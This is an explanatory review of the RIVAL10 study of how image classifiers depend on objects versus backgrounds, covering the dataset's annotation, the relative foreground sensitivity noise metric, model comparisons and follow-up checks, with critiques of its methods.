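# The RIVAL10 study of how image classifiers use objects and backgrounds (Moayeri, Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2022)

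## What the study asked and how its images were labelled

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as ship, dog or truck. People supply many photographs labelled with the right class, and training adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. Training doesn't indicate which part of a photograph contains the object, so a classifier can learn to recognise ships partly by the water around them.

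Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, set out to measure how sensitive image classifiers are to objects and to their backgrounds. Some photographs prompted the study because random noise added everywhere around the object harmed a highly accurate model more than noise added to the object itself. They measured harm as the fall in the probability that the model gives to the correct class, averaged over ten draws of the noise. They call their printed examples "cherry picked" and say that models are on average more sensitive to the object, but they also call such cases "surprisingly prevalent". When Moayeri (2025) reprinted the figure in a doctoral dissertation, *Trust through Transparency*, the caption said "atypical" instead. The open question was how large this minority of images is and which kinds of model produce it. They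 take the examples as evidence of a stark difference between how models and people recognise objects, though they did not test people on the noisy images.

Mazda Moayeri, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi worked at the University of Maryland, and Yogesh Balaji at Nvidia. They presented the paper as an oral, or short talk, at CVPR 2022, a leading computer vision conference. The conference accepted 2,064 of 8,161 submissions and selected 344 of the accepted papers, about 4% of all submissions, for orals.

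The foreground of an image is the pixels of the object that the class label names, and the background is everything else. Background reliance is how much a model's prediction depends on background pixels. A spurious feature often appears with a class but isn't part of it, such as the water in images of ships.

### Why accuracy cannot answer the question

People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on labelled photographs held back from training. These normally come from the same collection as the training photographs, so if most cows in the collection stand on grass, a model that has learned "grass" scores about as well as one that has learned "cow". Moayeri uses this example and notes that Corsican cows, which people often photograph on beaches, would expose the difference. To catch the fault by accuracy alone, a tester would have to guess which coincidence the model had learned and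 then collect photographs without it. *ShortcutProbe* (2025), a paper on detecting such habits, uses the example of waterbirds on land to show that a high score does not distinguish a robust model from one that is right for the wrong reasons.

The study's models scored between 91.8% and 99.7% on clean test images, but these scores don't show which parts of an image each model relies on. Moayeri and colleagues therefore altered one region at a time and compared the resulting drops in accuracy, which they combined into a score called relative foreground sensitivity (RFS). This method requires knowing which pixels belong to the object, and ImageNet's class labels do not include that information.

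Newer models still have this problem. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including some that learn from images and text together, and all of them lost accuracy as backgrounds became less related to the object.

### The models under comparison

The study compares two classifier designs, ResNets and vision transformers (ViTs). A ResNet processes an image with convolutions, small filters that slide across it and cover one neighbourhood of pixels at a time, so distant parts of the picture influence each other only after many layers. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, 16 or 32 pixels on a side in this study, and lets all the patches exchange information. DeiT is a ViT trained only on the standard version of ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The plain ViTs learned from a much larger version. DeiT compensates for having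 less data with heavy augmentation, meaning random alterations of the training images.

The models also differ in how they were trained. Most learned in the usual way, from images with class labels. Some of the ResNets were trained adversarially, on copies of the training images with small changes designed to fool the model, so that it learns to resist such changes. Contrastive training uses no class labels. It makes the model's internal representations of matching items more similar and those of other items less similar. In SimCLR the matching items are two altered views of one photograph, and in CLIP they are a photograph and its caption.

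### What ImageNet-9 had already done

Two years earlier, *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) had measured how much classifiers rely on backgrounds by cutting objects out and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Its benchmark, ImageNet-9, groups ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, vehicle and insect, each with 5,045 training images and 450 test images. ImageNet supplies a rectangle around the object for many of its photographs. Xiao and colleagues kept images with exactly one rectangle and outlined the object using GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings. They also removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. They then made seven altered versions of the images, including some without the object and some without the background. Three versions place the object on the background of another photograph from the same class (Mixed-Same),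 a random class (Mixed-Rand) or the next class on the list (Mixed-Next).

Their main measure, the BG-gap, is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions have the same pasted look, so the gap mostly reflects the effect of an uninformative background rather than of rough edges. A 50-layer ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6 points. Other pre-trained models had gaps of up to 14 points, and models trained on only the nine broad classes had gaps of 13 to 22. Models trained on backgrounds alone still got 40 to 50% of images right, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead.

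Xiao and colleagues did not consider all of this a defect. They note that people also use context, especially when an object is blurred. In their tests, the more accurate models also handled changed backgrounds better.

ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto new backgrounds, creating scenes that never existed, while the RIVAL10 study adds noise to one part of the original scene. People traced the object outlines in RIVAL10 and also marked visual properties of the objects, which ImageNet-9 does not record. The study also tested vision transformers, CLIP and SimCLR, which Xiao and colleagues had not. Moayeri and colleagues call RIVAL10 "significantly larger" than earlier datasets of this type, but it has only a little over half as many images in total as ImageNet-9, which has 45,405 training images and 4,050 test images. Only RIVAL10's test set is larger, by about 1,250 images.

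### Choosing the images and attributes

Each of RIVAL10's ten classes combines two ImageNet classes. Moving vans and semi-trailer trucks become "truck", Persian and Egyptian cats become "cat", and sorrel horses and zebras become "equine". The ten classes (bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck) match those of CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of very small images, so that researchers can apply familiar techniques to them. The classes are narrower than their names, so the study's results for "bird" cover only goldfinches and house finches.

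RIVAL10 contains 26,484 photographs, roughly 2,650 per class. The paper reports 21,178 for training and 5,308 for testing, which add up to two more than the total. The class counts sum to 26,484, so the error is probably in the split.

The study also labelled each image for 18 attributes, which are visual properties that a person might mention when explaining what an object is. Eleven are parts or markings (beak, coloured eyes, ears, floppy ears, horns, long snout, mane, tail, text, wheels and wings), and seven describe the whole object (hairy, long, metallic, patterned, rectangular, tall and wet). Each image has a yes or no label for every attribute. It also has segmentation masks for the whole object and for each attribute present, which mark every pixel as inside or outside that region. There are 112,707 yes labels, or about 4.26 per image, though planes average 5.8 and frogs 2.0. A linear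 classifier given only the 18 labels identifies the right class 93.3% of the time, so the attributes capture most of what separates the ten classes. Outside researchers have also used them, for instance in the case study of *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024).

### Who labelled them, and how well

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the images in two passes. Moayeri and colleagues required them to be in the United States and to have completed more than 95% of their tasks. In the first pass, workers answered the yes-or-no questions for $1.50 per 20 images, or about $9 an hour by the researchers' estimate. At that rate, the first pass cost roughly $2,000 before fees and check images.

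To qualify, a worker had to label 20 images for which the researchers had already fixed the answers. The exam scored precision, the share of a worker's yes answers that were right, and recall, the share of true attributes that the worker found. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because only about 24% of the answers in the finished set are yes, so a worker who always said no would be right about three times out of four. Of the 218 people who took the exam, 90 reached 0.75 on both measures, and 39 of those did the work. Each completed between 20 and 1,000 annotations. If these are counts of images, as the minimum of exactly one task suggests, the 39 workers could have covered at most 39,000, too few to label every photograph twice.

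In the second pass, workers used a polygon tool and a brush to trace each attribute marked as present in the first pass. They earned ten cents a mask, and Moayeri and colleagues expected each mask to take 30 to 45 seconds. A separate exam for this pass required five masks with an average intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.7. IoU is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

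During both passes, the team included images with known answers as attention checks. These made up about 5% of the total according to the main paper and 4% according to its appendix. Workers averaged 0.81 precision and 0.84 recall on them, meaning that about one yes in five was wrong and workers missed about one true attribute in six. The second pass could correct a wrong yes, because a worker told to trace a beak will notice that there is none, but it could not recover missed attributes, because workers traced only what the first pass had marked. The appendix says that every positive instance was marked, but the recall figure does not support that.

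For the masks the average IoU on attention checks was 0.745. This number matters most for the noise test, which depends on knowing where the object ends. If two masks have the same size, the share of its area that each has in common with the other is

2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) = 1.49 / 1.745 ≈ 0.85.

With a typical mask of this quality, about 15% of the noise meant for the object lands on the background, and an equally large patch of the object stays clean. Noise meant for the background covers that same patch. Because each condition contains some of the other, the results should understate the difference between them. Masks that err in one direction are a worse problem. A mask that lies wholly inside the object at this IoU leaves out a quarter of it, so a model that depends on the object's outline would look as if it depended on the background. The study uses the same masks for every model, so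 rankings of models are more reliable than absolute scores, but they could still be wrong because some models may depend on outlines more than others.

The object masks may be better than this. The 0.745 is a single average from a pass devoted to attributes, with no separate figure for whole objects, and an error of a few pixels lowers the IoU far more for a beak than for a ship. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi note in *Hard ImageNet*, which presents a later dataset, that a well-known object-detection contest counts any IoU above 0.5 as a success. But that threshold is for judging whether an object has been found, and the noise test needs to know where the object's edge is. For the later dataset, they collected five masks for each validation image and merged them by majority vote, which is worth copying.

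### What limits reuse

For the seven whole-object attributes, such as "metallic" and "wet", the dataset reuses the mask of the entire object, so a wet dog's mask also covers any dry parts of the dog. That leaves eleven attributes for testing how a model uses a particular region.

A more serious limit is that RIVAL10's test split contains photographs on which most of the models had already trained, because the dataset combines ImageNet's training and validation images and divides them afresh. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, or 1,000 for the 20 classes, so at least 4,308 of the 5,308 test images (81%) must be ImageNet training images. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge the leakage and reply that they wanted to learn what information models use, not to raise accuracy. This is a fair reply about accuracy, but a model may still treat a labelled photograph from its training data differently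 from a new one. The comparison is also uneven, because CLIP learned from a different collection of images, with captions. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri and colleagues avoided the problem by using only the RIVAL10 images from ImageNet's validation set.

The last limit is the dataset's licence. In the *Supplementary* file that accompanied the paper, the authors planned to release code and data under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the material. But the repository *RIVAL10* by Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), which now offers the data, analysis scripts and trained final layers of the models, carries a University of Maryland licence. That licence lets universities, non-profit bodies and research institutions download one copy for non-commercial use. It does not let them copy it or give it to a third party. A group that corrected the masks would need the university's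 consent to share the result.

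## How to measure background reliance with noise, and what 17 models showed

Moayeri and colleagues used the object masks to add random noise to the object and the background separately, then compared how much accuracy fell in each case. They tested 17 models, with designs and training methods from 2015 to 2021, and added four more to vary one setting at a time.

### Preparing the models

Most of the models choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but SimCLR and CLIP have no fixed list of classes. To give all the models the same task, Moayeri and colleagues removed each model's final layer where it had one, froze the rest, and trained a new final layer on RIVAL10's ten classes. This layer, called a linear head, scores each class with its own weighted sum of the model's features and picks the class with the highest score. Freezing the rest preserves the features the model learned in its original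 training, or pretraining.

The *Supplementary* file gives the settings: the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.0001, weight decay of 0.00001 and ten passes through the training images. It also lists the models, grouped here by type, and their accuracy on clean test images. "Robust" means adversarially trained.

| Group | Models in the main comparison | Pretraining images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
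| ResNet | 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers | ImageNet | 95.5–99.4% |
| Robust ResNet | 18 and 50 layers | ImageNet | 91.8–93.8% |
| SimCLR | ResNet, 50 layers | ImageNet | 93.9% |
| CLIP ResNet | 50 and 101 layers | Images with captions | 96.3% |
| CLIP ViT | Base, with 16- and 32-pixel patches | Images with captions | 98.4–99.2% |
| ViT | Tiny, Small, Base | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 94.8–99.6% |
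| DeiT | Tiny, Small, Base | ImageNet | 96.4–99.7% |

Differences in classification ability can still affect the score, although all the models exceed 90% accuracy and Moayeri and colleagues say this essentially controls for them. The 18-layer robust ResNet misclassifies 8.2% of clean images, about thirty times the largest DeiT's 0.26%.

### Adding the noise

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. For an image x, let M be the object mask, with 1 for each pixel inside the object and 0 elsewhere. The researchers draw a random number for every value in the image from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Calling this noise n, the two altered images are

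object noise: clip(x + n ⊙ M)

background noise: clip(x + n ⊙ (1 − M)).

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the mask removes the noise from one region and leaves it in the other. "Clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

The test uses seven evenly spaced noise levels, from σ = 30/255 to 210/255, or about 0.12 to 0.82. The photographs that prompted the study had noise of 0.24, about the second-lowest level. A picture looks grainy at the lowest level, and at the highest, more than half of mid-grey values end up at 0 or 1.

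Clipping also makes the noise uneven. A pixel value of 1 can only go down, so half of the random draws leave it unchanged. A white sky behind a grey plane therefore changes less than the plane does, even though σ is the same for both.

Each test image gets ten fresh draws of noise at each of seven levels. With about 5,000 test images, that makes about 350,000 trials per model (5,000 × 7 × 10), each with noise added to the object and to the background separately. Moayeri and colleagues' repository includes the trained heads, so anyone repeating the test can skip the training step.

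### From two accuracies to one score

Let a_fg be accuracy under foreground (object) noise and a_bg accuracy under background noise. The plain difference a_bg − a_fg is hard to compare across models. A model that resists noise well loses little in either condition, and a fragile one may lose nearly everything in both, so neither can show a large gap. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divide the gap by the largest gap possible at the model's average accuracy m = (a_fg + a_bg) / 2, which they call its general noise robustness:

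RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m)).

The denominator comes from plotting the model as a point in a square, with a_fg on the horizontal axis and a_bg on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. A model on the diagonal is equally accurate with noise in either region. The closest point on the diagonal to the model is (m, m), and a model above the diagonal is (a_bg − a_fg)/√2 away from that point.

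RFS is the model's distance from the diagonal divided by the greatest distance possible with the same m. If m is 0.5 or less, that maximum is √2 × m, which the point reaches at the left edge of the square, where a_fg is 0. If m is more than 0.5, the maximum is √2 × (1 − m), which the point reaches at the top edge, where a_bg is 1. A model below the diagonal gets a negative score, so RFS ranges from −1 to 1.

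Some invented accuracies show how the score behaves:

| Accuracy, object noise | Accuracy, background noise | Mean m | Gap | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

A gap of 0.20 gives an RFS of 0.33 in one row and 0.20 in another, and the smallest gap gives the highest RFS. When m is above 0.5, the denominator equals the sum of the two error rates, so RFS depends only on the ratio between them. In the bottom row, the error rate is 10% with object noise and 2% with background noise. This five-to-one ratio gives a high RFS even though neither kind of noise does much harm.

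RFS is also unstable when accuracies are near the ceiling. If the 0.98 in the bottom row were 0.96, RFS would fall from 0.67 to 0.43. The same two-point drop in the middle row, from 0.60 to 0.58, lowers it only from 0.20 to 0.18. For both reasons, anyone who reports RFS should give the two raw accuracies beside it. Moayeri and colleagues plot them by noise level next to the scores.

They average accuracies over noise levels in one plot and RFS itself in another, and the two methods can give different results. If the middle and bottom rows were one model at two noise levels, averaging its two RFS values would give 0.43, but computing RFS from the averaged accuracies would give 0.25. A replication should state which method it uses.

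A version for single images, iRFS, uses the same formula but replaces each accuracy with the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Researchers can use it to see how scores vary within a class and to find photographs where background noise does more harm than object noise. The ceiling problem is worse for iRFS. If the probability is 0.9990 under object noise and 0.9999 under background noise, iRFS is 0.82, although the model is practically certain both times. Histograms of iRFS can therefore include extreme scores for images that the noise hardly affected. The paper's scatter plots of the two probabilities help identify these images.

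### How the models ranked

The paper gives group scores only in plots, so the results here are rankings. Transformers generally kept more accuracy under noise than ResNets. Larger models also kept more than smaller ones, and size helped transformers more than it helped ResNets. These results reflect general robustness to noise, which RFS is meant to separate from how much a model relies on the object relative to the background.

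Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group, far below ordinary ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues call this "somewhat surprising" because earlier work had linked background reliance to greater vulnerability to adversarial changes, which suggests that adversarial training should reduce background reliance. The comparison is fairly clean, since the 18- and 50-layer adversarially trained models have ordinary counterparts with the same design and training photographs.

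One possible problem with RFS is that it does not subtract the mistakes a model makes without noise. These count in both conditions and pull the score towards zero. Suppose two models have clean error rates of 0.3% and 8.2%, roughly the extremes in this study, and object noise adds 8 percentage points of error to each while background noise adds 2. The more accurate model scores 0.57 and the other 0.23, even though the noise added the same amount of error to both. Robust ResNets and SimCLR, the lowest scorers on RFS, also have some of the lowest clean accuracies.

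The extra robust models suggest that clean errors aren't the main cause of the low scores. Adversarial training limits each change to a budget, ε, here measured by the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. The robust models in the main comparison were trained with ε = 3, and Moayeri and colleagues also tested versions with ε = 1. The 50-layer model has a clean accuracy of 97.3% at ε = 1 and 93.8% at ε = 3, but the budget made little difference to RFS. If clean errors explained the low scores, the more accurate version should have scored clearly higher. A replication could settle this by scoring only the images that each model classifies correctly without noise.

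The budget result also suggests that most of the effect is already present at ε = 1. The study did not include smaller budgets, so it can't show where the effect begins. It also did not include models trained against changes measured by other norms.

SimCLR had the next lowest RFS. It has the same design and training photographs as the ordinary 50-layer ResNet, so this comparison is fairly well controlled too. But SimCLR is only one network, and another contrastive method might give a different result.

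CLIP models scored below models with ordinary training in both families, and Moayeri and colleagues conclude that contrastive training generally seems to lower RFS. CLIP is weaker evidence for this than SimCLR because it also learned from different images and from captions. The *Supplementary* file lists CLIP's pretraining set as YFCC100M, a public image collection, but OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP describes a mix of existing datasets, such as YFCC100M, and a large portion from OpenAI's own crawling of the internet. A comparison model trained on YFCC100M alone would therefore not match CLIP's data. Outsiders can't match it exactly because OpenAI said it would not release the dataset.

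Moayeri and colleagues concede that unequal pretraining data is "not ideal", but argue that the data shapes a model just as its design and training method do. This argument is reasonable for someone choosing between finished models, but doesn't help determine whether contrastive training caused the lower score.

Model size is a smaller concern. Every group except the CLIP transformers includes a model with roughly 23 million parameters, and according to the *Supplementary* file, the same trends appear among these models alone. The CLIP transformers have 86 and 87 million parameters, about as many as the largest ordinary ViT, which has 86 million.

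### Transformers and the noise level

Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) rose with the noise level in transformers and stayed mostly flat in ResNets. At low noise levels, transformers sometimes had lower RFS than ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can shift their attention between regions depending on how corrupted the image is. This is plausible because all the patches in a transformer exchange information, but the noise test measures only accuracy, so it doesn't directly show whether attention shifts.

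The formula might produce part of the pattern. At low noise, a robust model makes few new errors, so the errors it already made on clean images make up a large share of its errors and lower its RFS. As noise adds errors, that share shrinks, and RFS can rise without any change in how the model uses the image. At high noise, the formula can limit a fragile model's score because it treats 0 as the lowest possible accuracy, while guessing among ten about equally common classes gives about 0.10. If object noise reduced a model to guessing while background noise left its accuracy at 0.50, RFS would be 0.67, not 1. ResNets lose more accuracy to noise than transformers do, so this limit could keep their scores down at noise levels where transformers' scores still rise. The study does not test either possibility, but recomputing RFS with clean errors removed and chance accuracy as the floor would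 be an easy check.

DeiTs scored much lower than plain ViTs. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that DeiT's heavy augmentation made it more sensitive to backgrounds. But the ViTs also learned from the larger version of ImageNet, and in the *Supplementary* file they present the same comparison as a way to inspect that dataset's effect. The comparison can't separate the two effects, but training a DeiT on the larger dataset, or a ViT on the smaller one with DeiT's augmentation, would.

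Patch size is easier to interpret, because the researchers compared ViTs of similar size with the same pretraining data. Going from 16- to 32-pixel patches lowered the average RFS across all noise levels. The researchers don't explain why, but a likely reason is that a larger patch more often contains both object and background, so the model receives the two already mixed. Clean accuracy also fell slightly, from 99.0% to 97.9% for the Small model and from 99.6% to 99.3% for the Base model.

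### Differences between classes

The object's class had a large effect on the score. Moayeri and colleagues plotted iRFS for four classes and five models of roughly equal size, and for some classes noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the object. The figure caption gives these classes as ships and birds, but the text gives them as ships and cats. "Birds" is probably right, because a later passage mentions the low scores of ships and birds, and the follow-up work also mentions low scores for birds. ViTs had high scores in every class. DeiTs' scores were mixed, with many images below zero.

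The size of the object may matter for birds. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri and colleagues note that the finches in RIVAL10's photographs are small and suggest that small objects lead models to use backgrounds more. This is plausible because a small object gives a model less to use. But a small object also leaves more background to fill with noise, which could lower the score even if the model used the object just as much.

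### Unequal regions

The main test uses noise of the same typical size per pixel, so the larger region receives more in total. The l2 norm of the noise grows with the square root of the number of pixels. If a bird fills a fifth of the image, the background has four times as many pixels as the bird, so the noise there has twice the l2 norm.

Moayeri and colleagues answered this objection by repeating the analysis with noise of equal l2 norm in both regions, at eight levels from 25 to 200. They report in the supplementary file that the trends were "near identical". The differences between classes were slightly smaller, and for DeiTs, birds now scored roughly the same as ships.

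Equal l2 norm also has a size bias, because it concentrates the noise in the smaller region. In the bird example, each pixel of the bird would get noise twice as strong as each pixel of the background. *Hard ImageNet* acknowledges that the two kinds of noise have opposite size biases. This makes the agreement more convincing, because a ranking produced by region size alone should have changed when the bias reversed. The model rankings look safe from this objection, and the class differences a little less so, since they shrank.

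### The ten-class task

A classifier with only ten options can use cruder clues than one with 1,000. Ships are the only vessels in RIVAL10, so a head that gives weight to water can separate them from cars, cats and planes. Water would help less in ImageNet, where it fits many more classes. The scores therefore reflect both a model's frozen features and a new head that learned an easy task. The original classifier might use the same features differently.

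In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri and colleagues dealt with this by testing a ResNet and a DeiT with both their original 1,000-class heads and new ones. They also trained heads to distinguish all 20 ImageNet classes that make up RIVAL10. CLIP also needs to be tested without an added head, since it can classify images by comparing them with written class names. The 2022 study left this for future work. OpenAI warns that linear heads can underestimate CLIP's performance, so CLIP's low RFS might not apply to how people usually use it.

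### What noise can show

Noise confined to one region does not occur in ordinary photographs, and models may react to it in ways that have little to do with how they process a clean image. Noise that fills only the object also leaves its outline visible against the clean background, so a model that recognises shapes may do well even though the object's surface is hidden. Such a model would seem less sensitive to the object than it is.

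Background noise can also lower a model's accuracy even if the model didn't rely on the background. A ResNet averages its features over the whole picture before the final layer, so noise around a ship may add misleading features to that average even if the model never used the water as a clue. Moayeri and colleagues fairly describe the drop in accuracy as a proxy for sensitivity. They also take a low RFS to mean that a model makes greater use of background information, but that claim needs evidence from a test that removes the background without adding noise, such as painting it grey.

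## How to check the noise test: grey patches, saliency maps and visual attributes

Moayeri and colleagues ran four further checks. Two of them, painting backgrounds grey and computing saliency maps, test the findings about backgrounds. The other two use the attribute masks to study which parts of the object matter to a model.

### Painting the background grey

The grey test sets every background pixel to 0.5, halfway between black and white, and leaves the object untouched. The study tested each model twice, first keeping the linear head trained on ordinary RIVAL10 photographs. Adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy. They also had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) in the noise test, so the same models ranked lowest on both tests. Transformers did well, which is consistent with their high RFS at the strongest noise levels. The paper gives the accuracies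 only in a plot and does not discuss whether the gap between DeiTs and plain ViTs reappears.

For the second round, the researchers trained new heads on grey-background images, with ten extra passes through the data. A new head can ignore features that respond to water or grass and use what the other features still contain about the object. Only the transformers' features supported an accurate new head. Those of ordinary ResNets did not, even though these models had a far higher RFS than adversarially trained ResNets.

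Either a ResNet's features never contained enough about the object, or the grey patch disturbs the features that describe the object. Moayeri and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that a change in one region alters a ResNet's representation of the unchanged regions much more than it alters a transformer's. This is plausible, but it strengthens the objection that a ResNet can have a low RFS without having used the background as a clue.

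Grey paint also biases the model's prediction. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) explains that a convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so a tester can't remove a region without filling it with something. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reprints an example in which a classifier labels a flatworm "crossword puzzle" after someone blanks out scattered squares of the photograph. A small ViT given the same kind of image keeps its answer or picks another reasonable label. Scattered squares probably mislead a model more than the single grey surround in RIVAL10, but the bias runs in the same direction as the study's result, because it hurts convolutional networks more than transformers.

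The grey test is therefore less reliable for comparing ResNets with transformers than for comparing ResNets with each other, since the same problem affects all ResNets. Even among ResNets, adversarial training could change how a network reacts to a flat grey area. A cleaner test for transformers is to drop the background patches and put nothing in their place. This isn't possible with ResNets, but a tester could repeat the test with several fillings, such as grey, blur and another photograph's background, and see whether the ranking stays the same.

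### Comparing saliency maps with the object

A saliency map estimates which pixels mattered most to a prediction. The study used GradCAM, which takes the grid of features from a late layer, weights each feature by how strongly the class score responds to it, and adds them up into a coarse heat map with values from 0 to 1. GradCAM does not alter the photograph, so the objections to noise and grey patches do not apply to it.

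Moayeri and colleagues compared the maps with the object masks. The *Supplementary* file lists five measures:

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| IoU | IoU of the object mask and the map's pixels above 0.5 |
| Density difference | Average saliency on the object compared with the average on the background |
| Average precision | How well saliency ranks object pixels above background pixels |
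| Saliency precision | Share of all saliency that lies on the object |
| Saliency recall | Share of the object covered by the pixels that hold 75% of all saliency |

Two of the formulas are worth checking before reusing these measures. The printed formula for IoU divides by the sum of the two areas without subtracting the overlap, so a perfect match would score 0.5 instead of 1. This is probably a slip, because the study reports an average IoU of 0.60, which the printed formula can't produce. The text describes the density measure as a difference, but the printed formula is a ratio. The reported average near zero for CLIP transformers makes more sense as a difference.

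Average IoU was similar across models despite large differences in RFS. The other measures did not reproduce the noise ranking either. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS but high alignment between saliency and object. Alignment was generally lower for plain ViTs, which did well on RFS. Someone with only the GradCAM maps would have missed the study's main result and might have concluded the reverse.

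The authors take this disagreement as a sign that saliency maps give an incomplete picture. But the disagreement alone doesn't show which test is at fault, and the grey test only partly resolves the question because it also alters the image. The two methods also measure different things, since GradCAM estimates what contributed to a prediction on a clean photograph, while the noise test measures the effect of damaging part of the photograph.

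GradCAM may also suit some designs better than others. Its maps usually had one or two clusters for ResNets but were patchy for transformers, and patchy maps overlap less with a compact object. The authors say they chose GradCAM for its popularity. They tried no other saliency method, and acknowledge that another might have agreed better with the noise test.

Saliency differed much more between object classes than between models, which supports the noise test's finding that class matters. One measure, saliency recall, conflicted with the noise test because it was higher for birds and ships. The authors attribute this to the measure's bias towards small objects, which a broad heat map covers easily.

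The maps were more useful for showing what the models responded to. The researchers sorted images by each measure and found the most interesting failures among those with the lowest density differences. In these images, the maps highlighted water and coasts around ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders around birds. For a 50-layer robust ResNet, the sorted images also suggested a response to dry leaves and sky. Some of the images were misclassified. These cues may explain the low RFS of ships and birds, which the noise test could only detect.

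Sorting lets a person look at the few worst heat maps instead of searching through thousands. But the worst cases can't show how common a cue is, and a bright patch on the water does not prove that the prediction depended on the water. A direct test would alter only the water in these images and measure the change in the model's predicted probability for "ship". RIVAL10 has no masks for water or branches, so someone would have to draw them.

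### Painting out one attribute

The researchers used the attribute masks to run a similar test inside the object. They painted one attribute grey, such as the wheels of a car, and measured how much accuracy fell. They left out the seven whole-object attributes, because painting out "metallic" would remove the entire car.

For most combinations of model and attribute, accuracy fell by less than 1%. CLIP ResNets lost the most, about 3.5% on average. According to the *Supplementary* file, attributes that people consider informative "are not very important to deep classifiers".

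That conclusion goes further than the test allows, because removing one attribute shows whether a model can classify an image correctly without it, not whether the model uses it. Suppose a classifier recognises a truck if it detects either the wheels or the long rectangular body. Painting out only one of them would not change the result, because the other would still be visible. Both attributes would therefore look unimportant, even though the classifier needs at least one of them to recognise a truck.

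RIVAL10's attributes overlap in this way, and Moayeri and colleagues note that some of the information in them is redundant. A truck without wheels can still have text on its side and a tall, metallic body, and a bird without a beak still has wings and coloured feathers. Any of these may be enough to identify the class, since there are only ten. A person would presumably also recognise a truck with grey wheels, so the result isn't evidence of a difference between people and models.

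Later work gives some support to the redundancy explanation. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) erased concepts from a model's internal features instead of painting over pixels. They looked for sets of concepts that preserve a prediction when only that set remains, and where no smaller part of the set would do. For photographs that an 18-layer ResNet correctly classified as cars, one version of their method found an average of 548 such sets per image. For cats and a different network, VGG19, the average was 714. When hundreds of different sets are each sufficient, many concepts can be removed one at a time without changing the prediction.

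This evidence is indirect. The method used its own vocabularies of 150 to 300 words, not the 18 attributes, and related words can multiply the number of sets. It also produced some odd explanations, such as the combination of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", which was one of the most common for ships that CLIP classified correctly. The counts make redundancy likely in general, but they don't show that wheels have a substitute.

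Researchers could use RIVAL10's masks to test directly whether the attributes are unimportant or redundant. They would paint out attributes in pairs and larger groups, then compare the results with painting out random patches of the object of the same size. If the attributes are unimportant, removing several should hurt performance no more than removing random patches. If they are redundant, performance should drop only slightly at first, then sharply when the last useful attribute is removed.

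The test should also deal with two smaller problems. A grey patch cut exactly to the outline of a wing still shows the wing's shape, so a patch that follows the outline less closely would remove more information. The averages also need a clear denominator, because it is unclear from the *Supplementary* file whether they include images that lack the attribute. If they do, greying out an attribute present in a tenth of the images could cause a drop of ten percentage points on those images but only one overall.

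### Matching neurons to attributes

Researchers often describe what a neuron detects by looking at the images that activate it most. If those images all show dogs and the heat maps cover the dogs' ears, researchers may call it an ear neuron. RIVAL10's masks made it possible to test this practice quantitatively.

Moayeri and colleagues used the 50-layer robust ResNet and the neurons in its penultimate layer, whose outputs feed the final classification. The procedure has five steps:

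1. Choose a class, such as dogs, and find the ten training images of that class that activate a given neuron most.
2. Make a GradCAM map for that neuron on each of the ten images, and keep the pixels with at least half the map's maximum value.
3. Compute the IoU between those pixels and the mask of an attribute, such as floppy ears, and average it over the ten images.
4. Repeat this for every neuron and match the attribute to the neuron with the highest average.
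5. Check the match on test images that played no part in the search.

The last step matters because the search picks the best of about 2,000 neurons on only ten images, so some high scores will be luck. The two matches that the study shows in detail still scored well. Neuron 1448 matched floppy ears in dogs with a mean IoU of 0.50, and neuron 542 matched wheels in cars with 0.60. If the two regions are equally large, they share about 67% and 75% of their area, respectively. That is good for a coarse heat map, given that the human workers averaged only 0.745 on their attention checks.

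The match failed when the researchers ignored class and took each neuron's top ten images from the whole training set. The heat maps still looked reasonable, but the neurons' activations did not separate test images with the attribute from those without it. Some of the results were:

| Attribute | Matched neuron | Average precision | Activation when the attribute is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 1448 | 0.521 | Higher on average |
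| Wheels | 542 | 0.464 | Higher on average |
| Floppy ears | 1448 | 0.308 | Higher on average |
| Tail | 260 | 0.196 | Lower on average |
| Beak | 260 | 0.090 | No clear difference |
| Mane | 260 | 0.068 | Lower on average |

Average precision here measures how well a neuron's activation ranks images with the attribute above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the fraction of images that have the attribute. Only birds have beaks, and they make up a tenth of the dataset, so the score of 0.090 for beaks is no better than chance.

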